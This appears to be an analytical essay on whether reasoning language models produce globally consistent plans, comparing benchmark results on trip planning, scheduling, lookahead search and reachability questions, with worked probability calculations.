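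Suppose the right answer is 40. A model that answers 42 every time has an error-incoherence of zero because none of its error comes from variance, and voting can't help it. A model that answers 38, 40 and 42 equally often has an average of 40, so all its error comes from variance and averaging its answers removes the error.

Longer traces don't make errors less systematic in every task. If a longer trace mainly adds random slips, error-incoherence should rise with its length, and the Tower of Hanoi results in *A model of errors in transformers* fit this prediction. In Checker Jumping, however, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini tended to make the same slip whenever they failed at one of the few hard moves, and more steps gave them more chances to reach one of those moves.

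### Long traces and hard problems

Wrong answers often come with long traces, but the length may not be the cause. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems, writing 2,000 tokens on each, and 30% of hard problems, writing 10,000 tokens on each. Its long traces end in wrong answers far more often than its short ones, but if stopping at 2,000 tokens would cut its success on the hard problems to 10%, the extra reasoning is helping.

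Comparing answers to the same problem removes most of this difference in difficulty, but it still doesn't prove that length causes errors. In *SokoBench*, each additional cell in the corridor added about 51 tokens to DeepSeek-R1's right answers and 86 to its wrong ones. The extra text may have caused mistakes, or the model may have lost count first, then written more while trying to recover.

Experiments that change the reasoning budget on fixed tasks avoid this problem, but they give little firm evidence that longer reasoning does harm. Removing a token cap nearly doubled a model's success rate in *Sanzaru*, the test of teamwork. Chance could explain Claude Opus's lower score at higher effort in *Reveree*, and many of the cases in Sun and colleagues' tests where models failed tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort.

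## Whether the advantage is global consistency

Reasoning models more often produce plans whose parts all fit together. Deliberation may help them consider the whole plan, or they may simply make fewer mistakes in each part. Fewer mistakes could account for much of the improvement in the available data. The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models choose early steps with later ones in mind. In small open models, thinking did little to improve their ability to tell which situations can arise at all.

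### Three meanings of global consistency

A claim that reasoning models have global consistency can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example from a trip | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint success: finished plans meet every constraint more often | The itinerary keeps to the budget, the timetable and every request | Whole plans are right more often, and by more than the accuracy of their parts predicts |
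| Foresight: the model makes early choices in view of later consequences | The model rejects a cheap hotel outside the city because the taxi fares would later break the budget | The model avoids first steps that look good but lead to a worse plan |
| Grasp of what is reachable: the model knows which states can occur at all | The model can tell that no itinerary includes both the island and the evening concert | Right answers about what can and can't happen, including that no plan exists |

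A model can have one of these without the others. In Blocksworld, it can produce a valid plan without foresight by first putting every block on the table. A model with good foresight may still fail to notice that a goal is impossible, because that requires ruling out every route to the goal rather than finding one.

### How far fewer mistakes can go

Suppose a plan has to meet 20 requirements, and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole plan is then right about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the model meets each requirement 98% of the time, the whole plan is right about 67% of the time. Correct plans become more than five times as common, even though the model does nothing to coordinate the parts.

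The travel scores in DeepPlanning allow a rough test of this explanation. Zhang and colleagues report the average share of eight groups of feasibility checks that a plan passes (F) and the share of plans that meet all the user's requirements (U). If all of these were independent and the eight groups were equally hard, the share of fully correct plans would be:

$$F^8 \times U$$

For GPT-5.2 with thinking on, this gives 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or 31%. The predictions in the table are rough calculations from the published scores, not results of the study.

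| Model | Predicted, thinking off | Observed, thinking off | Predicted, thinking on | Observed, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31% | 35.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 2.5% | 6.7% | 11% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.01% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 13.8% |

GPT-5.2 went from almost no correct trips to about a third, and its higher pass rates on the separate checks predict nearly all of that gain. The other two models did much better than predicted with thinking on, but they also beat the prediction with thinking off, so deliberation can't be the whole reason. With thinking on, Qwen3-Max produced eight times as many correct trips as the formula implies, which might suggest that its plans are unusually consistent.

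A likelier reason is that some trips are easier than others, so failures cluster in the harder ones. As with step accuracy, the average pass rate then underestimates how often a plan passes every group of checks. If half the trips are easy, and a model passes each group 95% of the time on those and 65% of the time on the rest, 35% of its plans pass all eight groups, about twice the 17% predicted from its average of 80%.

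Failures also cluster when there is no plan to coordinate. *ComplexIF* (2026) is a benchmark of instructions with several constraints. All 14 models tested met every constraint more often than the independence formula predicts, by an average of 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 points with three. The researchers attribute this to tasks that make all their constraints hard to meet. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), one model met each of eight constraints about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, whereas independence would predict less than 0.1%.

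To see whether thinking makes the parts fit together better, one can ask how many independent groups of checks, each passed at the model's average rate, would produce the observed share of correct plans:

$$n = \frac{\ln(\text{observed share}/U)}{\ln F}$$

If thinking improved coordination between the parts of a plan, and not just the accuracy of each part, n should fall when thinking is turned on. It stays at 7.1 for GPT-5.2 and falls slightly for the other two models, from 5.5 to 4.9 for Claude 4.5 Opus and from 3.6 to 3.4 for Qwen3-Max. The GPT-5.2 figure with thinking off is based on only about four correct plans in 960 attempts.

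The eight groups surely also differ in difficulty, which makes the calculation's prediction too high, just as a few hard steps do in a long task. This error partly offsets the one from clustering, so a close match like GPT-5.2's could be partly luck.

More importantly, some of the groups are global. A plan passes the time check only if no activities overlap and there is enough time for each journey. Other groups require the route to end where it began, the costs to add up and the restaurants to vary from day to day. Opening hours and the length of each visit are closer to local constraints. Because the average score doesn't show which groups improved, the calculation can't establish that thinking fixed only local errors. It shows that GPT-5.2 could have made most of its gain by passing more checks, without getting any better at combining them.

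Vasileva's experiments also support the simpler account. Asking models to plan before writing did not change how many constraints they could handle. Letting them correct their work or try five times allowed them to handle only one or two more. The only effective remedy was a higher pass rate on each constraint. However, the constraints hardly affected one another, so planning could do little to help. In a trip or a shopping cart, by contrast, a choice that meets one requirement can make another impossible to meet.

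HeroBench has such interactions, and its results point the same way. Thinking reduced Claude Sonnet 4's execution mistakes much more than its errors in choosing equipment, which depends on how the items work together.

### Stated and unstated rules

A model can check a plan against a constraint only if it has identified the constraint. *LRPlan* (Karthikeyan, Dehlan et al.) compared standard and reasoning models on TravelPlanner, an earlier trip-planning benchmark. Each request states some requirements, such as a budget or a preferred cuisine. The plan must also follow common-sense rules that the request leaves out. For example, it shouldn't repeat a restaurant, book a hotel for less than its minimum stay or abandon a car halfway through the trip.

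The table gives the results for 180 trips when the researchers simply asked each model for a plan.

| Model | Type | All stated requirements met | All unstated rules met | Whole plan correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | standard | 22.2% | 29.4% | 3.9% |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 41.1% | 17.2% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | standard | 23.3% | 19.4% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 45.6% | 16.1% | 11.1% |

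The reasoning models met all the stated requirements about twice as often, but they followed all the unstated rules less often. Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest that training for explicit reasoning may reduce a model's flexibility and common sense. But the models in each pair differ in more than deliberation, and the DeepSeek models differ by only six trips on the unstated rules.

A budget and the rule against repeating a restaurant are both global constraints, but only the budget is stated, so the distinction between stated and unstated requirements is different from the one between local and global constraints. Reasoning models did better on the stated requirements, which suggests that deliberation helps a model enforce the rules it has been given.

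DeepPlanning fits this explanation. Its prompt spells out many rules that TravelPlanner leaves unstated, such as not repeating restaurants and returning to the starting city. With those rules in the prompt, thinking improved the feasibility scores of all four hybrid models in the earlier comparison.

The TravelPlanner results also hint that the advantage of reasoning models may involve more than making fewer mistakes. If meeting the stated requirements and following the unstated rules were independent, about 13 of the plans from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, would have been fully correct, but 20 were. GPT-4o, a standard model, had only 7 fully correct plans when about 12 would be expected. These numbers are small, however, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were both close to their expected numbers.

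Karthikeyan and colleagues built a system that uses both kinds of model. It first extracts rules and common corrections from a reasoning model's attempts at ten practice trips. For each new trip, one model drafts a plan using those rules and another revises it.

| Model that drafts | Model that revises | Whole plan correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 15.6% |
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 11.1% |
| o3-mini | GPT-4o | 10.0% |
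| GPT-4o | o3-mini | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 21.7% |

In both families, the system did best when the standard model drafted and the reasoning model revised. GPT-4o scored 3.9% when asked directly and 15.6% when it filled both roles, so most of the improvement over asking it directly came from the rest of the system. Writing the rules down helped a standard model more than replacing it with a reasoning model did.

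The researchers also tested scheduling, using 63 sets of household, cooking and laboratory tasks. The prompt listed every action and its duration, so the models had the facts they needed. A good schedule uses waiting time, for example by washing vegetables while water boils. GPT-4o completed every task in 23.8% of the sets, and o3-mini did so in 55.6%. GPT-4o started an action before its prerequisites were finished 76 times, compared with 43 times for o3-mini. There were also 50 cases in which GPT-4o started an action while still busy with a different one, and 3 for o3-mini. The reasoning model's schedules were more consistent as a whole and contained fewer individual violations.

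Newer models can have the opposite problem with unstated constraints. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested models on questions where an unstated constraint either applied or had been removed. With thinking on, four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, kept applying the constraint after it had been removed, and answered at most 22% of those questions correctly. Their accuracy when the constraint did apply hardly changed. Raising the thinking budget from 256 to 16,384 tokens made almost no difference. A model that invents constraints when planning may reject good options, even if the resulting plan is consistent.

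### Choosing with later steps in view

Foresight is harder to measure than joint success, because a finished plan doesn't show why the model chose its first step. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning inherently lacks foresight. They model it as greedy choice, in which the agent scores each available action and takes the highest-scoring one without simulating what follows.

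Their proof that this can go badly wrong needs only two actions:

| Action | Score when choosing | Reward one step later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 100 |

A greedy agent takes A and ends up with nothing. The reward for B could be any number, so there is no limit to how much the agent can lose.

Beam search, which keeps several of the highest-scoring partial plans, has the same weakness. If it keeps eight and nine worthless actions score higher than B, it discards B before its reward appears. An agent that simulates one step beyond each action sees the reward of 100 and chooses B.

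Deeper lookahead can fail too if the rewards lie just out of range. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps can lose at least this many rewards of the maximum size:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

In a 21-step task, that is ten rewards for an agent that looks one step ahead and four for one that looks four steps ahead.

These proofs work because the scores can be misleading. If the scores reflected what each action leads to, the greedy agent would also choose B. A chess player who could judge every position perfectly would never need to look ahead. The theorems therefore don't show how well a real model's judgment of a step already accounts for later consequences.

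To test this in practice, Wang and colleagues had agents answer questions by moving through a database of linked facts. To find the currency of a novelist's birth country, for example, an agent would go from the novelist to a birthplace, then to a country and then to its currency. They made sure each database contained a path to the answer. They looked for myopic traps, which are first moves that score well but cut the agent off from the answer or make the path much longer. Their diagnostic experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small standard model, by default.

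The table gives averages over three sets of questions. Lookahead here means simulating two moves.

| Method | Average step of first error | First move was a trap | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 1.6 | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 2.0 | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 2.8 | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 3.2 | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE, the researchers' own method, runs 16 simulations of up to three moves each before every move. The language model compares the simulated paths, and FLARE uses the results to update the value of the moves that led to them. The agent then makes the best first move and plans again from its new position.

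To decide which action to simulate next, FLARE picks the one with the highest value of:

$$Q(a) + 1.4\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_a + 1}}$$

Q(a) is the average result of simulations that included action a, N is the number of simulations from the current position, and N_a is the number of those that included a. Suppose action A has averaged 0.6 over nine simulations and action B 0.4 over two. The formula gives 1.29 for A and 1.65 for B, so the next simulation uses B because less is known about it. If the simulations stopped there, the agent would still choose A, because it chooses its real move by the average alone.

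The methods performed equally well when Wang and colleagues forced the agents to start with a correct move, and all of them failed when the agents were forced into a trap. The first choice clearly matters in these tasks, but the trap results partly follow from how the experiment was set up. A move counts as a trap only if it ranks near the top on the same score that guides the greedy agent, so that agent is bound to pick many traps. Failure after a trap is also unsurprising, because a trap can make the answer unreachable.

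Final accuracy is better evidence. On the questions with the lowest scores, average accuracy across four standard models and two agent frameworks was 59.8% with greedy choice and 71.8% with FLARE. In one framework, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE scored 58.1%, almost the same as the much stronger GPT-4o with greedy choice (58.2%). FLARE also beat beam search and simple lookahead with similar token budgets, so extra computation alone doesn't explain its lead.

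These experiments show that lookahead helps standard models when software organises it for them. They don't show that reasoning models lack foresight, because Wang and colleagues define reasoning as greedy choice and their main comparison includes no model trained to deliberate. A reasoning model can simulate an action in its trace, find a problem and choose a different action before acting. Whether trained models do this has to be tested rather than assumed in a definition.

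One of Wang and colleagues' own results supports this objection. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, FLARE succeeded in 77.8% of tasks, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded in 77.4%. They credit the trained agent with partial lookahead but argue that it can't revise its early commitments as FLARE does. If so, being unable to revise lowered its success rate very little here.

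FLARE also has the advantage that its simulated moves in the database are always accurate, because software can follow a link and report exactly where it leads. A model that simulates moves in the text of a reasoning trace can get them wrong.

Evidence from trained reasoning models is mixed. In the four-in-a-row games that Chen and colleagues studied, the models' moves depended little on the lookahead in their traces, though the analysis left out several leading models.

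Bohnet and colleagues, however, see evidence in Gemini 3 Pro's traces that it simulated its Blocksworld moves. It sometimes found the shortest plan, even though the prompt listed the facts in scrambled order and the model had to work out the towers itself. A shortest plan wastes no early moves, so finding one is a sign of foresight when the choices interact. But the model found the shortest plan half as often when the order of clearing the towers mattered, so the evidence is weaker for the problems that need more foresight.

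A more direct test would compare one hybrid model's first choices with thinking on and off, on tasks with and without traps. If thinking improves foresight, it should reduce bad first choices mainly on the tasks with traps. If it only reduces ordinary mistakes, the improvement should be about the same on both kinds of task.

### Knowing which states are reachable

Some questions about a planning problem concern everything that could happen, rather than one plan. Huang, Zhang and colleagues studied such questions in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, using the ACPBench-Hard benchmark, which has 130 questions of each of eight types, 1,040 in total. A program checks the answers. The table illustrates six of the types with a Blocksworld problem in which a blue block sits on an orange one and the goal is to reverse them.

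| Question | Example of an answer | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions are possible now? | only unstacking blue from orange | operational reasoning |
| What does an action change? | after unstacking blue, the hand holds it | operational reasoning |
| Which step of this plan is the first invalid one? | picking up orange while blue is on it | operational reasoning |
| Which facts can or can't ever become true? | blue can never be on itself | structural enumeration |
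| Which action can never become possible? | stacking blue on itself | structural enumeration |
| What must be true at some point in every valid plan? | the hand holds orange | structural enumeration |

In the last type, the model has to give a landmark, which is a fact that must be true at some point in every successful plan. In the remaining two types, it has to give the next action towards the goal or steps that a plan can do without. These two types don't clearly belong to either ability.

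Huang and colleagues did not assign the types to the two abilities in advance. They fitted statistical models from educational testing to the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest gives each language model a single ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The version that fitted best, after a penalty for complexity, has two abilities and multiplies the chances of success on each:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\times\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

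Because the chances multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Suppose both difficulties are zero, and a model has an operational ability of 3 and a structural ability of −1. Its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.27, or 26%. Doubling its operational ability to 6 raises that chance to only 27%.

The second ability improved predictions only modestly, raising the share of held-out answers predicted correctly from 84.7% to 86.1%. Versions with more than two abilities did slightly better, but not by enough to justify their extra complexity.

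The researchers tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with thinking on and off. In a further condition, most of the models could also keep notes in files on the states they had visited and the dead ends they had found. The table shows the estimated change in each ability.

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
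| Thinking on | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Note files | +1.97 | −1.19 |

On this scale, an increase of 1.81 would raise a model's chance of success on the operational part of a question from 50% to 86%. Thinking therefore made the models much better at judging single actions and their effects, but not at judging reachability and landmarks. The estimates pool different models and have no confidence intervals, so the small declines may not be real.

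Some of the structural questions may also have been too hard to reveal any improvement from thinking. On average, the models got only 2.9% of the questions about impossible actions right. In a multiple-choice version with thinking on, they got 69% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They could often recognise an impossible action among four options but could rarely find one themselves. This fits the idea that searching through the possibilities is harder than judging each one.

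To test that idea, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of what was reachable, computed by a planning program. In a second condition, the model wrote its own program to produce such a list. In a third, it analysed its failures and tried again.

| Structural question | Thinking only | Model writes the program | Complete list supplied | Learning from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
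| Reachable facts | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% | 65.4% |
| Impossible actions | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

The complete list clearly helped with reachable facts. A false list lowered accuracy, and filler text of the same length had no effect, so the content of the list mattered. A list with only some of the reachable facts lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%, perhaps because the model treated anything missing from the list as impossible.

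The list didn't help with landmarks, possibly because a model may know what can happen without knowing what must happen. Analysing past failures helped more. Huang and colleagues conclude that only the list improves the structural ability, but by their estimate, learning from failures also improved it, by 0.45 to 0.71. The list therefore explains one part of the weakness, and the two abilities may be less separate than their labels suggest.

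The model's own programs mostly failed because they described the problem incorrectly and so explored the wrong set of states, much as GPT-5-mini misdescribed the Sokoban corridors. For the 325 of 1,040 questions where a program produced a correct enumeration, the model always gave the right answer.

None of the models in this study had more than 27 billion parameters, and stronger ones may judge better what is reachable. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of 360 obfuscated planning tasks, including some in domains with dead ends, such as Sokoban. This suggests that a model can avoid at least some dead ends. But a valid plan shows only that the model found one way to the goal, so it is weak evidence that the model understands states the plan never visits.

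Tasks with no solution test this more directly, and the models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested rarely recognised them. When the models planned without acting, 13 of their 22 successes came from a single task, in which the robot's grippers could never pick up a ball. Checking one kind of action is enough to discover this, without exploring many states. The models wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so they failed by almost always attempting a plan. The study compared prompting strategies rather than thinking on and off, so it doesn't show whether deliberation would make a model more likely to recognise that a task has no solution.
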